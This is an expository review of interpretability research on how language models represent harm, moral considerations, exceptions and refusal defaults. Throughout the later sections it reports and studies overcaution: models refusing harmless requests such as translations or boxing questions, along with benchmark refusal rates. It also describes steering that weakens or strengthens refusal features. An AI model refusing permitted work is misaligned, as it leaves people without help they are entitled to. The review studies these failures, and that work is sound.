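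They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models trained only to predict text, all 35 combinations of model and foundation did better than chance, though some only slightly. Later training made care stand out more in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Reblitz-Richardson's results come only from models without this later training, so they may not apply to the chatbots people use.

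In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the care direction included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. A surgeon's cut under anaesthetic is an injury without suffering at the time, so these features might stay inactive when the model reads about surgery, even if it represents the injury. This would be another reason, besides feature absorption, for a feature to be inactive. Neither study includes a direction for consent.

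Yu and colleagues also found that adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations raised the model's ratings on questions about that foundation, and subtracting it lowered them. The change was roughly proportional to the amount added in 68 of the 70 combinations. They repeated this on four of the models with the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each direction. These features had a stronger effect than the whole direction in 17 of 20 combinations.

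We would expect a proportional response if the model adds considerations into a score. But the researchers changed one direction at a time, and an override would show up only in how two considerations interact. Their questions were also about general values rather than specific cases, so we don't know whether a stronger care direction would make a model condemn the surgeon along with the mugger.

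Models might represent many moral considerations but use the same mechanism to evaluate them all. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three words or word pieces, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, while others differ in prudence, manners, craftsmanship or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

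The researchers tested attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied one head's output from the model's run on one phrase in a pair into its run on the other, then measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they had already identified ten heads that affected moral answers. These heads mattered about as much for other norms, such as those against rude remarks or risky shortcuts. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other norms when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times without it. Without that word, they also mattered about as much for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame.

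The heads also mattered on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an established set of moral test cases. Removing all ten took away 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' answers on acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models could still name the kind of norm at stake 81% to 92% of the time. Removing the direction for moral words weakened moral preferences by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

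These models seem to distinguish many considerations but evaluate them largely with shared components. This fits a graded boundary, but an override is also possible, because a consent signal could keep the injury signal from reaching the shared heads.

### When two considerations conflict

If a model only adds moral considerations together, its representation of a dilemma between care and authority should resemble the sum of its representations of care and authority. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

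The directions for care and authority together define a plane. If the dilemma is nothing more than a mixture of the two, its own direction should lie in that plane. The study measures how far it does so by

S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

where the dilemma direction has length 1. S is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it. At the best layer for each pair, S averaged 0.118. For planes defined by two unrelated foundations, it averaged 0.044. These values correspond to angles of about 70 and 78 degrees. A dilemma's direction is thus related to its two components, but about 88% of it, by this measure, lies elsewhere. Using all six foundations instead of two barely helped, raising the average over all layers from 0.091 to 0.109.

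This resembles a stored exception. The patient's agony overrides the rule about protocols, and the unexplained 88% could contain the blocking signal that an override needs. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this unexplained part contains features specific to the conflict, such as tension and trade-offs, and that the model represents the tension rather than a resolved judgement.

Much of the 88% may, however, reflect the style of the text. The dilemmas are short stories, whereas the sentences about single foundations are plain statements. In the full set of activations, the dilemma directions formed a separate group. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lay in the space spanned by the six moral directions, the dilemmas grouped with their component concepts instead. The study attributes the original separation to style.

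Imprecise directions would also leave a large remainder, and these may be imprecise because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. In a separate check, Reblitz-Richardson derived directions for the same six foundations from a published set of moral vignettes and compared them with the original ones. The cosines were between 0.07 and 0.21. Squaring the highest gives 0.04, so by the measure used for the dilemmas, two directions for the same concept had at most about 4% in common. This comparison used only five vignettes per concept, a larger model and a simpler way of finding directions. Even so, it makes a figure as low as 12% less surprising.

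A single strong signal for moral conflict should appear in all the dilemmas and make their directions similar. At layer 13, the directions for dilemmas with no foundation in common had a mean cosine of 0.196, lower than the 0.232 between single foundations. This is weak evidence against a general conflict signal, because the dilemmas had smaller training sets, which would reduce their mean cosine. It isn't evidence against a separate override for each rule.

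The probes also could not have learned about exceptions, because nobody had labelled the nurse's act as right or wrong. They only had to distinguish a dilemma from a neutral sentence, and an unresolved conflict is enough for that. For the same reason, the roughly equal contributions of the two foundations don't show that the model has yet to resolve the conflict. An exception is a conflict settled in favour of one side, so to find one, researchers would need probes that separate cases where care takes priority from cases where authority does.

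### Kinds of harmful request

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including employment scams, data theft and weapons. They worked mainly with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of all 55 probes, which is close to what Reblitz-Richardson calls collapse.

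The method probably contributed to the result. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones, and the safe prompts seem to have been the same for every kind of harm. The same design raised the cosine for unrelated concepts to 0.53. The harmful prompts also came from one dataset, so all 55 probes could have learned to recognise its style.

A short calculation shows how far the shared neutral set could go towards explaining the result. If k directions have equal length and the same cosine c with one another, the leading direction accounts for this share of the total:

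(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With 55 directions and a cosine of 0.53, the share is about 54%. A share of 95% would require a cosine of about 0.95. So if the shared set of safe prompts had as large an effect here as in Reblitz-Richardson's control, it doesn't explain everything. But with ten prompts per category and a common source, the effect may have been larger here.

The words that most activated the probes also suggest that the probes had learned something other than kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues list the top ten words for the weapons probe at one layer and the data theft probe at another. The two lists share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The probes' mean accuracy was only 65% on harmful and safe prompts from other datasets.

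Next, the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so more than one direction carried the information that separated harmful from safe prompts. The new directions were also similar to one another, though less so than the first set.

Removing all 55 original directions had little effect on behaviour either. The share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests went from 89% to 91%. If the model needed these directions to recognise harmful requests, we would expect it to comply more often without them. But subtracting a large enough multiple of the leading direction raised the share of safe responses to 100%. Steering a model with a direction can thus have a strong effect even if the model doesn't need that direction.

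A model may encode injury in more than one direction, which complicates the search for an exception. Suppose researchers remove one injury direction while a model processes a story about a mugging, and its output still condemns the mugger. The judgment may not depend on injury at all, or the model may be using another direction that encodes it. To find out, researchers would have to keep removing directions until no probe could detect the injury, then check the output again.

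The study also can't show where exceptions lie, because it doesn't pair each kind of harm with a harmless counterpart, such as a legitimate question about weapons. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper also warns that a cut-off chosen on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar for moral concepts. When the text changed from statements to stories, the directions still ranked moral sentences above neutral ones, but the old cut-offs for loyalty and authority worked little better than guessing. So when a probe misclassifies surgery, the cause may be the probe's cut-off and not the model's concept of harm.

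### Robins, penguins and surgery

Psychologists have studied concepts with blurred boundaries since the 1970s by asking people how typical members of a category are. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If models represent concepts in the same graded way, exceptional cases might simply lie far from a concept's centre.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with three classic studies of this kind, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They first grouped the items by how similar the models' representations were. These groups matched people's categories reasonably well, scoring about 0.55 at the models' best layers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To measure typicality, they calculated the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". For most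 models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, so a bird's closeness to the word "bird" was a poor guide to how typical people found it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a much closer match with human judgments. They gave Llama 3 70B a few descriptions paired with the words they describe, then a new description without its word, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for the moon. From the activations the model would use to produce the missing word, they could assign objects to people's categories with 90.6% accuracy. They could also predict people's ratings of particular features, such as the speed of different animals, with a median correlation of 0.817 across 52 category-feature pairs.

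The two results can both be right, because Xu and colleagues didn't measure typicality. A model could represent a penguin's size, speed and habitat accurately and still represent poorly how typical a bird it is. Xu and colleagues also used descriptions, which make clear whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, while Shani and colleagues used single words. But when Shani and colleagues put the words in sentences, typicality came out even worse at the layers that grouped items best, so a lack of context can't be the whole explanation.

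Their measure may partly explain this result, because the similarity between "robin" and "bird" may reflect how people use the two words as well as how birdlike a robin is. Xu and colleagues compared objects with an average of other members of the category, which is closer to what psychologists mean by typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies whose results also varied with the method. ChatGPT's typicality ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with people's, but a study that tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.41. The paper's own experiments, which used Italian words, found low agreement between models and people.

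Even if a model matched human typicality perfectly, we wouldn't know how it stores exceptions. A penguin is atypical and doesn't fly, but it is clearly a bird. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a geometry that can lose this distinction between an atypical member and a non-member. Each attribute has a direction and a cut-off, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. One of the paper's examples defines "bird" by flying, feathers and laying eggs, which, taken strictly, excludes penguins.

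Xiong also gives a softer version, which averages how well something satisfies each attribute. Suppose the three attributes count equally and a penguin scores 0.05 for flying and 0.95 for each of the others. Its average is 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a bird that satisfies all three, so the penguin counts as only partly a bird.

Suppose we define a wrongful cut by two attributes, "injures the person" and "against the person's will". A surgeon's ordinary operation might score 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, an average of 0.5. A case in which both the injury and the consent are doubtful, with 0.5 for each, has the same average. The average alone can't distinguish a clear exception from a borderline case, so researchers would have to look at the two attributes separately.

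Almost all the evidence on typicality comes from concrete things such as birds, fruit and furniture, and Xu and colleagues leave abstract concepts to future work. Their method probably transfers to moral concepts better than methods that use single words, because the word "surgery" covers both a willing patient and one whose husband threatened her, and only a description of the case can distinguish them.

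### Harm with and without a justification

No published study appears to have kept a harm the same, varied only its justification, and examined what changed inside a language model. The phrase pairs of Liga and colleagues come closest. Some of their moral pairs differ in consent, and some phrases include a reason, as in stealing medicine for a dying child. But other pairs differ in the harm itself, in honesty or in loyalty, and the main results average all the pairs together, so the ten heads could respond differently to consent and injury without the results showing it.

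In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) varied the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, while keeping the harm fixed. They changed the mechanism for diverting the trolley in 15 versions and who the people were in 16. They then ranked the model's most active neurons and counted those that an automatic system had described in ethical terms. They detected no difference between the two sets of versions in how highly these neurons ranked. Saving five lives was the justification in every version, so the comparison can't show how the model represents a change of justification. They also didn't intervene on any neurons.

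Researchers could now combine these methods on the surgeon example by writing matched accounts of the same incision in which the patient refuses, agrees, or agrees under threat, and measuring both the care direction and the input to the evaluation heads. The exception is at least partly inside the model's concept of harm if consent reduces the harm it represents, and outside that concept if the represented harm stays the same and only the evaluation changes. The interaction test with a threat could then help distinguish an override from a weighted sum.

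## Defaults that a model switches off when it meets contrary evidence

The clearest known example of an override inside a language model concerns knowledge rather than harm or consent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when a user talks to the assistant. Features for familiar people and topics suppress these default features.

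The researchers found this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. They first trained a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons compute, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they replaced the neurons with these features, left the attention heads unchanged, and added a correction wherever the features failed to reproduce the original activations. Then they calculated how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones, removed the connections that hardly affect the output, and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

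For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A graph like this describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

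### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Michael Batkin is not a known athlete. When Claude continued a text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", because a sport is the most likely thing to come next. When a user asked which sport he plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the graph for the apology, one pathway starts from the word "sport" and pushes Claude towards naming a sport, while a competing pathway runs through a group of "can't answer" features and pushes it towards apologising. Features that respond to any conversation with the assistant activate the "can't answer" features directly, even when nothing suggests that the question is difficult. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

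Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate general "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

The interventions mostly agreed with the graphs. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes began its reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

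This mechanism can also explain an error. When Claude was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. When it was asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude could recognize his name without knowing his papers. A model could make the same mistake about consent if a patient's "yes" switched off the default against cutting her and nothing checked whether her husband had threatened her.

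### Similar features in Gemma

Independent evidence comes from Google's Gemma 2 models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into "known" entities, for which the model got at least two facts right, and "unknown" ones, for which it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group but not the other. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from the made-up *20 Angry Men*.

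These features work for all four kinds of entity, so they aren't a memory of individual cases. But a model has to memorise which names are familiar, since nothing in the name "LeBron James" shows that he is famous. Many memorised names therefore seem to activate one general signal.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that had learned only to predict text, but changing them also affected the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat model decline almost every question about unknown entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Later training appears to have reused a distinction the model had already learned. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

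*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) audits the two Gemma features and casts doubt on how much the model normally relies on them. Che and Li confirmed that strengthening the unknown-entity feature makes Gemma 2 2B decline many more questions about unknown entities, 79% of 400 instead of 33%. But this pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary questions. When they set it near the top of its natural range, the share of questions declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

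They also swapped the features' values between 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. The model declined to answer the question about the unknown entity 27.7 points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the question about the known entity reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 points, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Swaps in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of it. All four effects were small enough to be due to chance.

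A further test compared two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered nothing. This suggests that the activation contains the information that improves accuracy, but that this feature alone is not enough.

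The test can detect an effect. When Che and Li swapped 147 features for singular and plural subjects together in a very small model, the swap reproduced about 95% of a difference in grammar. Gemma may also spread its response to familiar names over many features. Lindsey and colleagues used unusually strong changes, so we don't know whether the features they found in Claude would pass a test at natural values.

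*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction which perfectly separates made-up entities from real ones barely affects whether a model declines to answer. This held in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

### Whether declining is always the default

Other models seem to do the opposite and answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined an obscure question about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of these wrong.

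Kazei found several features that mark Qwen's refusals but none that marks its wrong answers in general, and concluded that Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines as an exception. The failure to find a feature for wrong answers is weak evidence, because the dictionary of features captures only about half of the variation in the model's activations. Qwen's behaviour is stronger evidence, since it declined only when a question contained a particular cue.

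Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, so Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma. Its difference from Qwen3 may come from post-training. Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published report on Qwen3 describes no such step.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced this decision through the layers of ten models from five families. They compared the score of the most likely first word of an answer with that of the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "I don't know". Some components in the earlier layers pushed the models towards answering, and others in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the questions that had no answer. Strengthening the later components,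 even a thousandfold, did little to reduce these unsupported answers.

Llama 3.2 3B is one of the ten, although Kazei counts it among the models that decline by default. The two findings are compatible because Kazei judged Llama by its responses to recent questions, while Nguyen and colleagues measured the order in which its parts act. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions, many about a passage that lacked the answer. A push that comes first in the network need not be a default in the logical sense, which depends on what the model does when it has no relevant evidence.

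Their result also does not show a graded boundary, even though they describe the decision as a sum of contributions. Any model of this type computes its scores by adding up its components' outputs. An override would still appear in that sum, as a smaller contribution from a component that an earlier one had suppressed.

### From specific harms to harmful requests

The best evidence that Claude has a general signal for harmful requests comes from the same study as the "can't answer" features. Claude 3.5 Haiku would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections of a general "harmful request" feature back through the network, many led to features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacked software.

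The specific features respond mostly to text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones respond mainly when a user asks the assistant for something harmful. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining-style text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that a model first learns many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these to a new general concept of a harmful request, which triggers a refusal. They inferred this from the finished model and did not observe the connections forming.

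If this is right, an exception could act at two points. Evidence that a question about deep cuts comes from a surgeon might stop the injury features from activating the general feature, or the general feature might stay active while the evidence blocks the refusal. An exception of the second kind could cover many harms at once. If neither worked, the model would refuse the surgeon, which is over-refusal. The study doesn't trace a request that sounds harmful but has a good justification, so we can't tell which Claude does.

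In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how models decline harmful requests and unanswerable questions. They wrote 213 matched sets of four questions. In one set, for example, a question might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and another for a real person's private number, each paired with a similar question that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the change in activations between the refused and answerable versions to get a direction. In the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

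A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of refusal also became more distinct in later layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that 11 kinds of refusal share a core of features and that each kind also has features of its own.

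This is moderate evidence that part of what Lindsey and colleagues found about unfamiliar names extends to harm. But the shared direction might represent only the act of declining, which both kinds of refusal involve. A model could use one mechanism to decline and different ones to decide when a refusal is unnecessary. Son and colleagues also kept only questions that all six models already handled as intended, so their results describe clear cases.

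### A right answer that the model doesn't give

A harmful purpose can also interfere with an answer that a model would otherwise give. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 factual questions, each with two possible answers. The model got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

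Claude usually still represented the right answer. One of its features responds to correct answers, and it was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The researchers use this feature as a stand-in for what the model represents as true. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, casts doubt on whether such features explain how models answer these questions. The post covers only Llama 3 models, and by its own account its method could have missed a mechanism that relies on these features.

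To explain the errors, the researchers looked at how attention heads select among earlier words. A head gives each earlier word a score that depends on how well the word's features (the "key") match the features at the current position (the "query"). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a way to break this score down into contributions from pairs of features.

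With an ordinary question, the query contains a signal that the question calls for an answer, and the key at the right option contains a signal that this option is correct. Together they raise the right option's score, so the head selects it. If the purpose is harmful, the query also contains a feature for refusing and offering an alternative, and the keys also contain features for harmful content. This second pair lowers the right option's score. The table uses made-up numbers to show how this could change the answer.

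| Contribution to the head's score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an answer, and the option is correct | 5 | 2 |
| Wants to refuse, and the option looks harmful | −4 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 |

In this example, the signal for the right answer is as strong as before, but the head selects the wrong option because the penalty falls mainly on the right one. In Claude, the wrong option often scored only slightly higher than the right one. Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to the errors. Weakening the harm signal on the right option didn't reliably help, perhaps because Claude represents harm in several places.

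An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If Claude were deliberately choosing wrong answers to hide the right ones, we would expect a score nearer to zero. The result is more consistent with interference between two signals, though a model could also hide an answer by choosing at random.

The version of the model trained only to predict text still answered every question correctly after the harmful sentence. Later training must therefore have produced the behaviour, but the researchers don't know whether it built the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. The same refusal feature seems to act when a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, a request Claude often answers by suggesting the user see a doctor.

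### How closely these cases follow the logic of defaults

Claude's behaviour with unfamiliar names matches Reiter's default logic fairly well. We could write the rule as "user's question : no known answer / decline", where the conversation supplies the prerequisite. Claude declines to answer about Batkin because nothing conflicts with the assumption that it has no answer. For Jordan, the "known answer" features conflict with that assumption, so the rule no longer applies.

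The features vary in strength, unlike a default rule, which either applies or doesn't. As the researchers made the "known answer" features more active during the question about Josh Batson, Claude became steadily more likely to invent a paper. Jordan's name also suppresses the "can't answer" features and separately supports the answer "Basketball", so in Pollock's terms it provides both an undercutting and a rebutting defeater.

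The running example also needs another layer, in which a threat defeats the patient's consent and restores the default. Lindsey and colleagues restored Claude's default artificially, by weakening the features that suppress it, but they didn't trace a case in which a fact in the prompt restored it. When asked about Karpathy, Claude needed to restore the default by registering that it couldn't name his papers even though it recognised his name, but it failed to do so.

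In the questions with a harmful purpose, the model still represents the right answer, but another signal keeps it out of the reply, as in an override. The refusal feature almost never interacts directly with the "correct answer" feature. It adds a penalty to the same score and leaves that feature's contribution in place, so it works more like a rebutting defeater than an undercutting one. A small enough penalty would leave the answer unchanged, as it would with a graded boundary.

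The harmful purpose also has the opposite effect from the patient's consent, since it makes an ordinary factual answer objectionable, while consent makes an otherwise wrongful cut permissible. A model could learn from its safety training to withhold answers when it detects a bad purpose without learning to stop refusing when it is given a good one.

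## Harmless requests that models treat as harmful

A harmless request can have nearly all the features that usually mark a harmful one. For example, a novelist might ask for the French translation of "How do I kill a person?". The sentence is violent, but translating it hurts nobody, so declining would be over-refusal. The model's concept of harm may be imprecise and include the translation. Or the model may represent the translation as harmless but refuse anyway, because its training tied refusals to something else, such as violent words. Only the first would be a fault in how the model represents harm.

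### How researchers build the test cases

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use the harmless sense of a word, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?". Others involve a harmless target, such as killing weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a knockout punch in boxing. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

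Many of these questions don't involve exceptions. A rule about drugs doesn't cover a can of coke, because "coke" has two meanings. The punch in boxing is a real exception, because it injures someone who has agreed to the risk.

Questions with a harmless setting led to the most refusals in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 outright and partly refused the other, compared with 38% outright refusals over the whole test. It usually recognised the setting. For example, when asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't give advice on killing people in a video game or in real life. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. But Llama 2 was also following Meta's standard instructions, and without them it refused only 14% of the test's questions outright. Much of the problem therefore came from those instructions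 rather than from what the model had learned about killing.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless requests. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, including about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused.

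Some of the hard requests may deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the requests that pass the vote could still be harmful. That would be about 1,440 in a set of 80,000, more than the whole hard set. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones, so selecting requests that models refused would tend to pick out the harmful ones.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. We would expect this if models gave requests similar scores for harm and differed mainly in the score at which they refuse, or if they judged harm equally well and differed in how readily they refuse.

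### Current scores

Recent models refuse very few of the safe questions in XSTest. Jordan (2026) tested several models in August 2026 for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused 0.4% of the safe questions (one in 250), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 0.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% and GPT-5 mini refused 2.8%. The test is now too easy to show much about the best models, and Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated.

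Models still refuse harmless requests on harder tests. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the hard requests from OR-Bench, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of its conversations. The classifier therefore caused about three-quarters of the failures that a user would see, and researchers who want to study a model's concept of harm have to exclude such blocks. Developers sometimes accept these errors deliberately. Anthropic writes that, as a precaution, the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless uses.

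A refusal rate also doesn't show how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 18 models on requests about biological research, also reports Youden's J, which here can be calculated as:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of safe requests refused

J is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of safe requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of the dangerous requests and 60% of the safe ones scores 0.3, while one that refuses 80% and 5% scores 0.75, although it refuses less often. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the models also hedged but helped with requests that could serve both good and bad purposes, and a count of refusals does not include these responses.

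### What training ties to a refusal

Safety training usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model can learn to associate the refusal with harmless parts of these requests. For example, a model trained to refuse to help make a video with fake customer testimonials may also learn to refuse harmless requests about making videos.

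To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them, but a model that has seen only refusals may refuse everything. In a more informative test, with ordinary harmless requests mixed into the training, the model refused 71% of the harmless versions, but only 45% after the researchers reworded them to be less like the originals. In a similar experiment with Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had activations closer to those of the harmless versions than the requests it answered did.

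Adding harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones reduced unnecessary refusals far more than adding a large number of general harmless requests. With about 22,000 general harmless requests in its training, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 modelled on the harmful ones, it refused 1%, though it also answered more harmful requests, 8% instead of 1% on one test. A model trained on requests about both stealing from a filing cabinet and lawfully searching one can learn that mentioning the cabinet doesn't make a request harmful.

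These results fit both explanations, because a filing cabinet could make a request seem harmful or trigger a refusal directly. Evidence from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) favours a direct trigger. Models trained on replies with a fixed opening phrase refused more harmless requests than models trained on explanations alone. This happened even when the phrase had nothing to do with safety and so could hardly have taught the models anything about harm.

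In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) inserted an unrelated word associated with harm into requests. Refusals rose in all eight models they tested, even on requests where one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, could reliably name the misplaced word when asked in a separate chat. In a related test on harmless requests, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. Qwen may therefore have misread the requests and correctly judged what it thought they asked for, rather than refusing despite knowing that the word was irrelevant.

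### Wrong refusals inside Llama

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared what happens inside the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B when it refuses wrongly and when it refuses rightly. They gave it five tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, translating it, answering questions from it, decoding a cipher, and rephrasing. Some of the texts were ordinary, some sounded dangerous but were harmless, and some were harmful.

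The study counted a refusal as wrong if the task was harmless, whatever the text Llama was asked to work on said. For example, refusing to judge the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" counted as wrong. The study didn't count rephrasing as a harmless task, because rewriting a call to violence more persuasively can do harm. The comparison used 48 wrong refusals, 75 right ones and 157 harmless requests that Llama answered.

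To see which requests Llama represented similarly, they calculated silhouette scores, which measure how well a set of points divides into groups. For one request, the score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the request's average distance from the other requests in its group, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. If a is 55 and b is 100, the score is 0.45. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

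When the researchers grouped the requests by task, the average score reached 0.45 at layer 12. When they grouped the requests within each task by whether Llama refused or answered, it reached only 0.17, at a later layer. A translation request that Llama wrongly refused was therefore close to translation requests that it answered, rather than in a separate region with the harmful requests.

This closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because requests for the same task began with the same instruction. A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer. Translation requests would probably form a group whether or not Llama treated the sentences in them as harmful.

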